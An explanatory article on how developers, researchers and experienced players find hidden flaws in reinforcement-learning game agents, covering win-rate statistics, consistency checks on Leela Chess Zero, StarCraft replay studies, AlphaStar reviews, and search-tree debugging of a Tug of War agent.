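# How expert users look for hidden flaws in game-playing agents with interactive testing tools

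## Why testing an agent by its win rate can miss flaws

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses actions in a game. Developers now usually build such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the program plays a very large number of games and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. Agents trained this way play chess and Go better than any person, but they can still contain errors. An agent may win most of its games while making false predictions about them, or it may play badly in situations that its tests never reached. Because an agent's win rate can miss such flaws, researchers have built interactive tools that knowledgeable people (the agent's developers, other AI researchers and experienced players) can use to look for them, and have studied what those people find.

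### How an agent picks a move

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines this by four parts: the possible states of the environment, the actions available to the agent, the probability of reaching each next state after a given action, and the reward for that step. In chess, a state is the position on the board plus details such as whose turn it is, and an action is a legal move. The reward might be 1 for winning the game and 0 for everything else. A policy is a function from states to actions, so it determines what the agent does at each decision point, when it has to choose.

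In a reactive agent, a neural network chooses an action from the current state without explicitly looking ahead. A planning agent first builds a search tree of possible futures, then chooses an action by comparing the branches. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning agent with three learned parts. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and both players' actions. A value function estimates the chance of winning from a state. An action ranker discards unpromising actions to keep the tree small enough to search. A chess program doesn't need a learned transition model because the rules give the next position exactly.

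A small invented case shows how the parts combine. The agent can attack or defend, and the opponent can answer either action on the left or on the right. The value function gives these chances of winning:

| Agent's action | Opponent answers left | Opponent answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Defend | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Under the minimax rule, the agent assumes that the opponent will pick the answer that is worst for it. Attacking is then worth 0.3 and defending 0.6, so the agent defends. Now suppose the 0.9 is wrong and the true chance is 0.4. Attacking is still worth 0.3 and the agent still defends, so nobody watching the game could notice the error. If instead the 0.3 is wrong and the true chance is 0.8, the agent still defends even though attacking was the better action.

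Search trees interest people who look for flaws because they show an agent's reasoning steps. Lam and colleagues point out that most explanations of reactive agents don't; they may show which parts of the input influenced an action, for example. Lam and colleagues assume that the search procedure itself is sound, so any mistake must come from the learned parts. A person can then check the predictions one by one without having to check the planner's arithmetic. This approach needs a tree whose states people can read. Some agents, such as MuZero, plan over learned internal codes, and in 2022 Lam and colleagues knew of no reliable way to translate those into terms a person could check.

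### What an average leaves out

Testers usually evaluate an agent by letting it play a sample of games and averaging its total reward per game, without examining how the agent works. If a win earns 1 and a loss 0, the average is the win rate.

Averages are poor at revealing rare events. Suppose an agent plays 300 independent games and never once shows some serious failure. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work out what follows in such a case, for medical trials in which no patient has suffered a given side effect, and the mathematics carries over unchanged. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n games without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

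(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An agent that plays 300 games without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Statisticians estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of games. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. An agent that fails in one game out of 200 on average would get through all 300 games without a failure about 22% of the time. These calculations assume that the games are independent. If a deterministic agent plays the same deterministic opponent from the same starting position, all 300 games will be identical.

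A win rate can miss a flaw even when the flaw arises several times during testing. For example, an agent might win 85% of its games and have a flaw that arises in 2% of all games, turning half of those from wins into losses. The flaw lowers the win rate by one percentage point. Over 300 games, the standard error of the win rate is about two percentage points (the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 300), so the tester could not reliably tell the flawed agent from a repaired one.

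Random sampling takes an impractical number of episodes when an agent is very reliable. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) note in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes, or complete runs. They trained a simulated humanoid body to stand, using about 300,000 episodes, and the trained agent fell about once in 110,000. A tester sampling at random would have needed more episodes than the whole of training to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall. When they compared 50 versions of the agent saved during training, 36 never fell in the random test, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. A search program found a fall within a median of 33 episodes, after learning from the falls of earlier, weaker versions which starting postures were dangerous. That speed-up comes from a control task with no opponent and may not transfer to games,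 but random sampling needs just as many episodes in games to detect failures of a given rarity.

A high average also reveals little about where the remaining failures are. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of Cart Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Every successful test earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish a narrow success from an easy one. The paper's method tries the hardest-looking tasks first (in Super Mario, levels with more enemies and pits) and otherwise spreads its tests evenly, because earlier work had found that an agent may manage a difficult task and fail an easier one. The method cut testing effort by more than half compared with random tests.

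The average has another limit that larger samples don't fix, which is that the 1% bound applies only to games like those in the sample, with the same sorts of opponents and starting positions. If no opponent in the sample ever plays a certain strange strategy, we learn no more about it from a million games than from 300. This is Lam and colleagues' main objection to evaluation by expected value. The best-known example is in Go, where agents of superhuman strength have lost to simple strategies that researchers designed against them (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*).

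### Flaws in reasoning and flaws in play

An inference flaw is a false prediction or estimate in the agent's reasoning, such as the wrong 0.9 in the table above, whether or not it changes the action chosen. Lam and colleagues found real inference flaws in an agent that plays the strategy game Tug of War. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents, yet it predicted that damaged bases would regain health, which the rules never allow.

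A behavioural failure is a bad action, or a pattern of bad actions, that an observer can see in play. Fluri and colleagues give an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine of superhuman strength. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder that gave White a chance of checkmate, and after it was played Leela's estimate for Black dropped to 0%. Here an inference flaw led to a behavioural failure. But one often occurs without the other, and a tester who watches only the play will miss every false estimate that leaves the action unchanged.

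Studies of testing also differ in where their flaws come from. Leela's blunder was a hidden flaw, which the evaluators did not know about before they looked. A planted fault is a defect that researchers introduce on purpose. Natan and colleagues planted faults in seven standard environments, including the video games Pong and Breakout, by inserting functions that can replace the policy's chosen action with a different one. For example, a command to move the Pong paddle up could become a command to move it down.

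Planted faults are easier to score than hidden flaws because researchers have the full list and can count the faults a person missed, not just those they found. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to spot than one left by training, so success with planted faults is weaker evidence of how well people find unknown ones.

### Knowing that an output is wrong

To find a flaw, a tester needs a way to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to automate oracles, from formal specifications to comparisons with earlier versions of a program. When none of these is enough, a person must judge the output, using informal expectations and knowledge of the field.

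For whole games, the oracle (the means of judging whether a result is correct) is often trivial. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) use an agent that has to land a spaceship with little fuel, and the tester checks whether it landed without crashing or running out of fuel. Anyone can also see who won a game of chess. But Fluri and colleagues argue that once a program plays better than its examiners, people can no longer establish whether a given move was correct. An apparent blunder may be a sound sacrifice that the examiner has not understood, and a natural-looking move may lose. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats every oracle as a fallible aid to judgement that can lead to a miss, where the tester passes a faulty output, or a false alarm, where the tester condemns a good one. An expert who reviews the moves of a much stronger player can make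 either error.

Knowledge of the rules gets round part of the difficulty. The rules of a game fix relations between outputs even where nobody knows what the outputs should be. If White and Black exchange their whole setups, and the turn to move passes across with them, the player to move has exactly the same prospects as before. Suppose an engine gives that player a 70% chance in one version and 55% in the other. Nobody needs to know the true figure to conclude that at least one estimate is wrong, and wrong by at least 7.5 percentage points. Fluri and colleagues write the general form as

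P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where the x's are inputs, f is the model under test, P is a relation between the inputs and Q is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. Software testers know the technique as metamorphic testing. In the spaceship example of Gross and colleagues, the tester increases gravity and expects the agent to use more thrust.

Fluri and colleagues ran such checks on Leela, whose evaluations range from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). An amateur can verify any contradiction these checks find. In 200,000 random positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board should not affect the evaluation, doing so changed it by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. In 400,000 positions from real games, swapping the two sides' setups changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. Leela's evaluation also sometimes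 changed drastically after a player made their only legal move, which cannot alter the prospects. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

Passing all the symmetry checks proves little, because a useless program that gave every position a 50% chance would also pass them. A violation shows that something is wrong, but not which of the two outputs is at fault. Some useful rules hold only most of the time, so a case they flag is worth a closer look but may be a false alarm.

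### What testers know, and what makes a tool interactive

Writing such a rule takes knowledge of the game, and deciding where to apply it may take knowledge of how the agent works. Lam and colleagues count on their users having both. An AI expert, trained in how such agents are built, knows that the win probabilities in a tree come from a learned function and that learned functions tend to be unreliable in situations that were rare in training, but may never have played the game. A domain expert, who knows the game well, can see that an attack came too late or think of an opening that no sensible opponent would try, perhaps without knowing what a value function is. Testing is a separate skill that consists of habits such as changing one thing at a time, trying extreme values, and asking how many games are needed to support a claim. One person can have all of this knowledge, but studies that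 recruit "experts" have often recruited people with only part of it.

Much testing needs no expert once it is under way. Gimitest, a tool by Gross and colleagues, takes a trained policy, a game environment and a testing method, then runs the tests and logs the results. The method may well adapt as it runs, steering towards starting positions in which the agent does badly, but the definition of doing badly stays fixed until somebody rewrites it.

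With an interactive tool, a person looks at each result and decides what to ask next, which can be a different kind of question. When the developers of the Tug of War agent found it predicting troops that no building could have produced, they ran the same query for another type of troop, got far fewer matches, and began to suspect that training had included too few of the first type.

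## Experienced StarCraft players examining an agent through replays

One of the simplest interactive tools is a recording of a game that the viewer can pause, rewind and search. A recording shows what an agent did but not what it predicted. Researchers at Oregon State University examined how people use such recordings in two papers released in 2017 and presented at conferences in 2018. Both papers concern StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight for control of a map. Both players act continuously instead of taking turns. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own forces and has to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is doing.

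### Ten pairs of players and a supposed AI

Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, recruited 20 undergraduates who had played StarCraft for at least ten hours. They excluded computer science students because they wanted domain experts with no training in AI. The participants averaged 93 hours of casual play and 47 hours of competitive play, but one student with 1,000 hours in total raised those averages considerably, and half the group had 40 hours or less of casual play. Most knew the game well enough to follow it but were far from professional level.

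The researchers put the students in pairs so that they would talk as they worked. Each pair examined a 16-minute game, and the researchers told them that one player was an unfinished AI with some flaws. Both players were actually human professionals at a 2016 tournament. The researchers had looked for a real agent that played well enough but hadn't found one. The students generally believed the story, and one attributed a habit of the supposed AI to its programming.

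Because there was no agent, the researchers had no list of agent flaws to score participants against. They asked each pair to make sense of the AI's decisions and to write down "key decision points", meaning events by either player that were critical to the outcome. The results are therefore evidence of how people search a recording, but they don't measure how many flaws people find.

The students could pause, rewind or fast-forward the replay and change its speed. They could move around the map, click on a building to see what it was producing, or open lists of each player's units and of everything under construction. They could also restrict the view to what one player could see. They worked in pairs, with one partner using the controls for the first half of the game and the other for the second. Afterwards the researchers played back a video of the session, stopped it at some of the pair's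 pauses and clicks, and asked what had prompted each one and whether the pair had found what they expected.

The researchers then coded the sessions by sorting questions, clicks and written notes into categories. They checked agreement on a sample of 20% to 24% for the written notes and the reasons behind the clicks, and once it reached 80%, one person coded the rest. They divided the students' questions between them without checking agreement, because they had already reached 80% using the same categories on remarks by professional commentators.

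### Information foraging

Penney and colleagues interpreted the sessions with information foraging theory, which treats a person looking for information like an animal looking for food. The information lies in patches, such as a region of the map or a list of units. Cues are visible signs of what a patch may contain, such as a link on a web page or two armies approaching each other. From the cues and past experience, the person estimates how valuable the information in another patch would be and how much effort it would take to get there, and can misjudge either. They move when they expect to get more value for their effort than they would by staying.

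Pair 3 wanted to know whether the human player was building anything new. Two clicks would have opened a list of everything in production. Instead, they searched the map for buildings that could produce units and looked inside them one at a time. They needed seven such steps to get their answer.

Earlier research on foraging had mostly studied websites and program code, where a person has a few links to choose from at each step but may have to follow a long trail. In StarCraft the trails are short, but there are many of them at once and they soon become outdated, because professional players make several hundred actions a minute. The students spent much of their effort keeping up. The researchers asked them about 141 of their moves around the recording. Of these, 46% were to monitor the general situation, 21% were to check whether something they already knew about had changed, and 26% were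 responses to a new event.

### What the students noticed and missed

The pairs took 21 to 61 minutes to review the 16-minute game and recorded 228 key decision points. Of these, 114 concerned building or production, 98 fighting, 26 movement and 23 scouting, with some points counted in more than one category. Every pair recorded at least one fight, and fights drew attention away from everything else. Scouting continued throughout the game, and students said it mattered, but they almost stopped recording it once the fighting began, about five minutes in.

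New bases, which players build to gain more resources, give the best measure of what the pairs missed because the game file logs every one. There were eight in the game. Eight of the ten pairs recorded at least one as a key decision, but only Pair 3 recorded them all. On average, those eight pairs recorded roughly four-fifths of the new bases.

Pair 7 missed the last base, which a player began building at 13:45, when there were hundreds of objects and events to follow. The pair had recorded three earlier bases, so they would probably have wanted this one too. But they were following groups of soldiers that turned out not to matter to them, and which one participant described as "still just chilling". They paused the recording only to write notes and never rewound it, so they had no second chance to see the base.

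Penney and colleagues traced nine missed bases to distractions of this kind, eight of them involving units that were fighting or seemed about to fight. Pairs missed the 13:45 base most often. Some also missed the base at 1:30, when the game contained only 13 objects, so a crowded screen can't be the whole explanation. A pair may also have seen a base and not thought it critical. Because the pairs had written down other bases, the researchers inferred that they wanted to record these too.

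Pairs that took longer didn't reliably record more new bases. Pair 3 spent 55 minutes and rewound 12 times, nine of them to look up times the researchers had asked for. Pair 10 spent 61 minutes and rewound even more but recorded only six new bases, while Pairs 1 and 2 each recorded seven in about 21 minutes.

### What people asked and what commentators answered

Professional StarCraft matches have live commentators, who must work out what the players are doing while explaining it. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) analysed ten games from leading tournaments, covered by 16 commentators working in pairs. All the players were human. The commentators had much the same viewing tools as the students, but they couldn't pause or rewind the live games.

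The researchers removed jokes and other irrelevant remarks, which left 1,024 explanations, and coded each by the question it answered. They took the categories from Lim and Dey's work on what users ask about automated systems and added one for judgements of quality. Two researchers separately coded 34% of the explanations and reached 80% agreement, measured as the labels both applied divided by the labels either applied. An explanation could answer more than one question, so the commentators' percentages below are shares of 1,349 labels.

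| Type of question | Students' questions | Commentators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening or has happened? | 148 (73%) | 595 (44%) |
| What could happen? | 16 (8%) | 376 (28%) |
| Why did the player do that? | 14 (7%) | 27 (2%) |
| How should one play? | 9 (4%) | 233 (17%) |
| How good was that action? | 8 (4%) | 112 (8%) |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 7 (3%) | 6 (under 1%) |

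The low number of "why" questions surprised the researchers, because Lim and Dey had found that people wanted "why" explanations most. Two pairs asked 140 of the students' 202 questions, but "what" questions were also the majority among the other pairs, at 73%. Many "what" questions were about basic facts, such as what a unit was, how many there were or when a player had built something.

"Why", "why not" and "how good" questions come closest to a search for flaws. The students asked only 29 of these, or 14% of all their questions. About half of the "why" and "why not" questions came up when a student saw something unexpected or didn't see something they expected. For example, one student noticed a large army sitting in a corner and asked why the player hadn't sent it to fight. The count may be too low, because students sometimes expressed a doubt as a remark. The researchers didn't count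 it as a question when one student said it was interesting that the AI still hadn't used certain resources.

Commentators may have avoided "why" because the answer usually has to connect two moments in the game. To explain why a player is building air defences, a commentator may have to go back to when that player first saw enemy aircraft, while new events appear on screen. Dodge and colleagues also considered that a well-informed audience may not need such explanations, and their data can't distinguish between the two possibilities. This matters to designers of explanation tools because people learn best from "why" explanations, according to the later paper *Wait, but Why?* (2021).

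The commentators had quicker ways to explain a player's actions than going back over earlier events. They often described the situation and then said what might follow, leaving the listener to work out the reason. They also stated general rules. One said that when four enemy units are across the map, a player needs more cheap fighters and so can build fewer workers, which explains why the player has stopped making workers.

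### Where professionals looked

The commentators searched in a fairly regular order. They kept the list of things under construction on screen almost all the time. They opened the list of each player's units 51 times, 30 of them in response to signs of combat, such as two armies coming close together. They looked up past losses and similar totals only 13 times in the ten games, and ten of those came just after a fight. They also switched 36 times to what one player could see, usually to judge how well that player had scouted.

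Even with this routine, the commentators had the same main difficulty as the students. While one pair was showing a fight at one player's base, the other player lost a base elsewhere. Neither commentator saw it, and they had to work out afterwards what had happened.

In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021), Penney, Dodge and colleagues compared the students with professionals who had commentated on the same game. Only three of the ten student pairs kept the construction list on screen throughout. The commentators mentioned scouting 18 times, mostly after the students had almost stopped recording it. That comparison favours the commentators, because the researchers counted everything the commentators said about scouting but only the scouting events the students wrote down as critical.

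Two student pairs noticed that the supposed AI had failed to upgrade its army. The commentators, who knew that the player was human, pointed out the same weakness.

### Professionals examining AlphaStar

The 2021 article studied a real agent, AlphaStar, which DeepMind had trained partly by reinforcement learning. AlphaStar had beaten two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. The researchers analysed the live commentary on these matches and videos in which MaNa and a commentator called Artosis reviewed the games with time to pause and rewind.

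Artosis started his review with written questions, including one about workers. Players generally consider 16 workers the right number for mining minerals at a base, and the game displays that number as the target. AlphaStar often used more than 20. During the live matches, the commentators at first described the extra workers as hardly worth having. In his review, Artosis checked the income figures at various points and found AlphaStar earning more than its opponents. At one point it had 24 workers to MaNa's 17.

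He then looked for reasons a player might want the surplus. Extra workers would replace those lost in a raid, and they could move to a new base as soon as it was ready. Neither reason is confirmed, because the recordings couldn't show how the same agent would have done with 16 workers. But an expert who immediately marked the extra workers as a flaw might well have been wrong.

The reviewers were more confident about some other weaknesses. MaNa had used a single transport aircraft to make AlphaStar march its whole army back and forth across the map several times. Artosis concluded from 11 games that AlphaStar made most of its mistakes around ramps, the narrow slopes where an opponent can block the path and split an advancing army. But AlphaStar also won games by charging up ramps where a human player would have hesitated.

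Replays do little to help experts explain moves like these. Artosis found many he couldn't account for, and warned against inventing a reason for each. MaNa complained that he could see no consistent habits, possibly because DeepMind had entered several differently trained agents under one name. Penney and colleagues had no full list of AlphaStar's flaws, so nobody knows what share the two reviewers found.

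In all of these studies, viewers chose where to look and when to stop. The same group then developed AAR/AI, a fixed sequence of questions for assessing an agent's decisions, and built a custom StarCraft II game to test it in.

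## Developers looking for errors in an agent's search trees

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how five people who had helped to build an agent for the custom game Tug of War searched its predictions for errors. A replay would not have shown them these predictions, some of which broke the rules of the game.

### The game

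Tug of War runs on the StarCraft II engine but is much simpler than the full game. The map has a top and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at their end of each lane. A new wave of units sets off every 30 seconds. Just before each wave, both players choose a lane and buy buildings there. From then on, each building produces one unit per wave. Players can't control the units, which walk towards the enemy base in their lane and attack whatever they meet.

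The three types of unit have different prices. Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines. The first player to destroy either enemy base wins. If all four bases survive 40 waves, or 20 minutes, the player who owns the base with the lowest health loses.

Players also have to decide when to save. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) used the same game, with each player starting with 150 minerals (the game's currency) and receiving 100 more each round. Players can buy up to three pylons, each adding 75 minerals per round. Buying all three raises income from 100 to 325 per round, but saving for one leaves less to spend on defence.

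A player may have tens to tens of thousands of possible purchases at a decision point. Both players can see all the units and buildings, but not how much the opponent has saved. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) notes that one could calculate the opponent's savings from earlier purchases, though few people could do it quickly. Fights involve some chance, so the same purchases don't always lead to the same result.

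Three rules of the game later helped the testers spot false predictions. Nothing repairs a base, so its health can never rise. A player with no Immortal building can't have any Immortals. Units fight only in their own lane, so a purchase in the top lane has no effect on the bottom one.

### How the agent plans

Before each wave, the agent receives a summary of the game. The summary lists the health of the four bases, the agent's money, both players' buildings and the number of units of each type in each quarter of each lane. It leaves out the exact positions and health of individual units. The agent's predictions take the same form, so a person who knows the game can read them.

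The agent then uses its three learned parts (the action ranker, the transition model and the value function) to look two waves ahead:

1. The action ranker scores the possible purchases and keeps 20 for the agent and 10 for the opponent.
2. The transition model predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later for each of the 200 combinations.
3. From each of those states, the agent repeats the process with five purchases of its own and three by the opponent. This gives up to 3,000 states one minute ahead.
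4. The value function estimates the agent's chance of winning from each of these final states.
5. The agent works back through the tree with the minimax rule and picks the purchase with the highest resulting value.

Minimax leads to cautious play here because it models the opponent as seeing the agent's purchase before responding, although in the real game both players buy at the same time.

Lam and colleagues trained one neural network both to rank actions and to estimate how the game will end. After it had played against a pool of earlier agents for two days, they thought it was probably better than most people with some experience of the game. A game can end in eight ways, because any of the four bases may be destroyed or may have the lowest health after wave 40. The network estimates the probability of each ending, and the agent's chance of winning is the sum of the four that favour it.

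Lam and colleagues trained the transition model separately, on records of games played by the trained agents and by agents that played at random. The model predicts a single next state for each pair of purchases and ignores chance. They considered this accurate enough for strong play because small variations between fights tend to even out.

### When a false prediction changes the choice

The following invented tree has one step, two purchases by the agent and two replies. The agent's bottom base has 300 of its 2,000 health left.

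| Agent buys in | Opponent buys in | Predicted health of agent's bottom base | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top lane | Top lane | 280 | 0.80 |
| Top lane | Bottom lane | 700 | 0.70 |
| Bottom lane | Top lane | 290 | 0.60 |
| Bottom lane | Bottom lane | 250 | 0.55 |

Minimax gives each purchase the lower of its two values:

Top lane: min(0.80, 0.70) = 0.70

Bottom lane: min(0.60, 0.55) = 0.55

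The agent buys in the top lane. But the base can't go from 300 health to 700, so the prediction in the second row is impossible. Suppose that an accurate model would have predicted 100, and that the value function gives the agent a 0.20 chance of winning from there:

Top lane: min(0.80, 0.20) = 0.20

Bottom lane: min(0.60, 0.55) = 0.55

One false prediction made the agent choose the worse purchase. It now buys in the bottom lane and defends its damaged base.

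Suppose the first row were 0.15 instead of 0.80, perhaps because the opponent's units in the top lane would beat the ones the agent is buying. The top lane would then be worth min(0.15, 0.70) = 0.15 with the impossible prediction and min(0.15, 0.20) = 0.15 with the correct one. The agent would buy in the bottom lane in both cases, so the same error about the base's health would have no effect on play.

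In the real tree, each first purchase has ten replies, and the agent can reject a good purchase because it rates the outcome of a single reply as much worse than it is. Agents that average over many simulated futures are less sensitive to isolated errors. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) argues that, under certain assumptions, MuZero's search still settles on the best action as the number of simulations grows, even with random errors, if those errors average to zero. Averaging wouldn't help with a model that regularly predicts too much health, because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

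### Five developers and 13 lost games

Three of the five testers were the main software developers, and the other two had designed the agent's architecture and learning algorithms. They worked together for about four hours over several sessions, looking for as many flaws as they could find. Lam and colleagues expected people like these to be the first users of such a tool, and wanted to see whether experts could use it before trying it with anyone else.

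The testers knew the rules of the game, the code and which kinds of situations had been rare in training, so an outsider with the same tool might have found much less. The study also had no comparison group, such as a second team with only the replays, so it can't show how much the search trees helped.

The team collected 13 games that the agent had lost to other agents in its training pool, assuming that reasoning errors had contributed to the losses. This was a sensible way to find flaws quickly, but it excluded games the agent had won despite a serious error and strategies that no agent in the pool used.

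The testers started from a replay with a numbered timeline. When they selected a decision point, they saw a graph of the agent's estimated chance of winning for each of its 20 purchases, sorted from best to worst. A button then opened the search tree. Each predicted state appeared as a small map with the units in place, and the base health bars showed predicted damage in red and remaining health in green.

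At first the tree showed only the line of play that minimax considered best for both sides. The testers could open the next-best purchase, follow any line to its end, and move lines next to each other to compare them. At decision point 20 of one game, the best line had the agent buying one Marine building and one Immortal building in the top lane while the opponent bought five Marine buildings there. The agent estimated an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the opponent's top base. It estimated 84.0% for its fourth-best purchase.

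The tool didn't show when the action ranker discarded a good purchase, because that purchase never entered the tree and so produced no false prediction to notice. The errors that Lam and colleagues describe all come from the transition model or the value function, but the action ranker may have made errors too.

### Choosing where to look

Thirteen games of up to 40 waves could contain 520 search trees, and a single tree could hold thousands of predicted states. In four hours, the team would have had less than half a minute for each tree, so they had to decide which ones to open.

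The developers soon stopped examining the early decision points. The agent gave nearly all its purchases the same chance of winning, and there was little on the map to check. Lam and colleagues explain that a strong agent can recover from a poor choice early in the game, so the choice has little effect on its chance of winning.

The team then focused on moments just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning. Minimax values each action by the opponent's most damaging reply, so if every prediction and value were correct and the tree included every reply, the estimate would fall from one wave to the next only through bad luck in the fighting. A large drop suggests that a prediction or value in the earlier tree was wrong, or that the action ranker left out the purchase the opponent made.

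They also looked for decision points where the estimates varied sharply between purchases. At one of these, the estimated chance of winning was fairly low even for the best purchases and fell steeply further down the list. Lam and colleagues suspected that decision points like this contained clear flaws. They didn't compare these with decision points chosen at random, so we can't tell from their success how much time the strategy saved.

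A program could make some of these choices. Lam and colleagues mention a measure from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, which picks out states where acting at random would be much worse than choosing the best action:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the value of action a in state s, the maximum and average run over all actions, and t is a threshold. If four actions have values of 0.90, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, the average is 0.35 and the difference is 0.55. If the values are 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, the difference is 0.03, so a tester using this measure would probably skip the state.

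These measures depend on the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong. If a Tug of War agent fails to predict a dangerous attack, it may give all its purchases similar high values, and a measure based on differences between those values will not flag the state that the tester needs to see. Drops in the estimated chance of winning are a little more reliable, because the estimate should eventually fall as the attack succeeds, but the drop may come several waves after the mistake.

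People may not notice what such a measure leaves out. Huang and colleagues showed participants a few supposedly critical moments from the video game Pong. Participants trusted the agent much less when it took a wrong action in one of these moments, but their ratings didn't fall significantly when the set omitted a moment that should have been critical.

### The errors they found

The most obvious error was a base that regained health. In one tree, the agent predicted that damage would leave its bottom base with almost no health by decision point 39. For decision point 40, it predicted that the same base would have more health than before. The team thought the agent needed more training in situations where its own bases were close to destruction. It had rarely been in that position late in training, because by then it was winning most of its games.

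In another tree, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two Immortals in the bottom lane at decision point 15, although the opponent didn't have the buildings to make them. The agent had an Immortal building of its own in that lane, but it rarely bought one there. The team suspected that the agent had seen too few examples to learn the connection between a unit and its building.

The testers found the next error by comparing two branches of the same tree. In both, the agent and its opponent bought only in the top lane, so the bottom lane should have developed identically. But the transition model predicted different numbers of Marines there in the two branches. The model doesn't simulate chance, so at least one prediction must have been wrong.

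In a fourth case, the agent kept planning past the point where it expected to lose. It predicted that its bottom base would have roughly zero health at decision point 26, which should have ended the game. But the tree continued to decision point 27, where the value function gave the agent some chance of winning. Minimax then passed this value back to the start of the tree, where it could make a losing purchase look better than a sound one.

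Lam and colleagues classed this as a flaw in the value function, but acknowledged that the fault might lie in the procedure that builds the tree. That procedure could have treated a health of nearly zero as zero and stopped. The repair depends on the cause, because more training might never remove the error if the program doesn't recognise the end of a game. Testers therefore sometimes need to check the search procedure as well as the learned parts.

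The last example is less clearly an error because it doesn't break a rule. Two very similar series of purchases led to very similar states, but the value function predicted that the agent would probably win by destroying the top base in one and the bottom base in the other. The testers could see this only because the value function estimated the chance of each kind of win separately. A single overall chance of winning might have been much the same in both cases.

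Small differences can sometimes decide a game, so an expert has to judge whether a jump like this is plausible. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues give a more extreme example from an agent for the same game. The agent estimated a 98.7% chance of winning with one purchase and 0.5% with another that differed by a single Marine. Their later interface plots the agent's estimates along a timeline to make sudden changes easier to find.

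None of this explains why the agent lost. To find out, someone would have to correct a false prediction and rerun the search, as in the invented tree, to see whether the agent chose a different purchase. Lam and colleagues don't report doing this.

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* gives a clearer example of how a misjudgement can lead to defeat. Its agent also played Tug of War, but did not build a search tree. Facing a large attack on its bottom base, the agent had 1,500 minerals but bought only one Baneling building, then lost the base and the game. A breakdown of its estimates showed that a larger purchase would defend the base, but that the agent gave more weight to the damage its Banelings might later do in the top lane. The agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

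The agent won most of its games despite making many false predictions. Some of the errors would have made no difference to its choices, and the action ranker may also have kept the search away from states that the transition model handled badly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) suggests that something similar happens in MuZero, which uses learned preferences to guide its search. When the researchers removed this guidance in Lunar Lander and Breakout, planning with the learned model failed completely. Nobody has reported the same test on the Tug of War agent.

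### From one error to a script

Most of these errors are easy to describe in general terms. Once the team had seen a base regain health, they could write a script to look for every other case by comparing each base's health in a predicted state with its health in the previous state and reporting any increase. The script needed no judgement about strategy and could check far more predictions than five people could read.

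The team ran it on every state in every tree from six lost games. In four of those games, the agent had predicted a rise in base health just before its defeat. Some of the predicted rises were larger than 10%, which Lam and colleagues thought could easily lead to bad decisions in close games. The size matters because a neural network's predictions are approximate, and an error of a few points out of 2,000 may be harmless.

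Finding the error in four of six lost games is weak evidence that it contributed to the defeats. Even if the six games were a random sample of the agent's losses, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 22% to 96%. The team didn't run the script on games the agent had won, so we can't tell whether the error was more common in defeats. Lost games also tend to end with a badly damaged base, and the team already suspected that the transition model was least reliable in that situation.

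Later counts suggest that the error was widespread. Lam and colleagues (2022) examined 103,520 predicted transitions from a single lost game and found that the opponent's top base gained health in 26,540 of them. These cases appeared at almost every decision point after the first two. An error this common could appear just before a defeat without having caused it.

Many of the agent's errors were also hard to see. Khanna and colleagues used scripts to collect ten natural errors from an agent of the same design, then checked them by hand. To test whether players could spot the errors, they had to exaggerate nine of the ten because the effects were too small to notice easily. People browsing a tree will tend to find the largest errors first, and a script can then find smaller ones of the same kind.

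A script can't find a kind of error that nobody has thought to describe. To find those errors, someone still has to explore the trees, and Lam and colleagues compared doing this without a set procedure to looking for a needle in a haystack. They suggested that a future tool could show how closely each part of a tree resembles parts already checked, so that testers could see how much remained. The group's next tool used the idea behind the script and let users write their own checks as query rules.

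## AI researchers writing rules that an agent's predictions should obey

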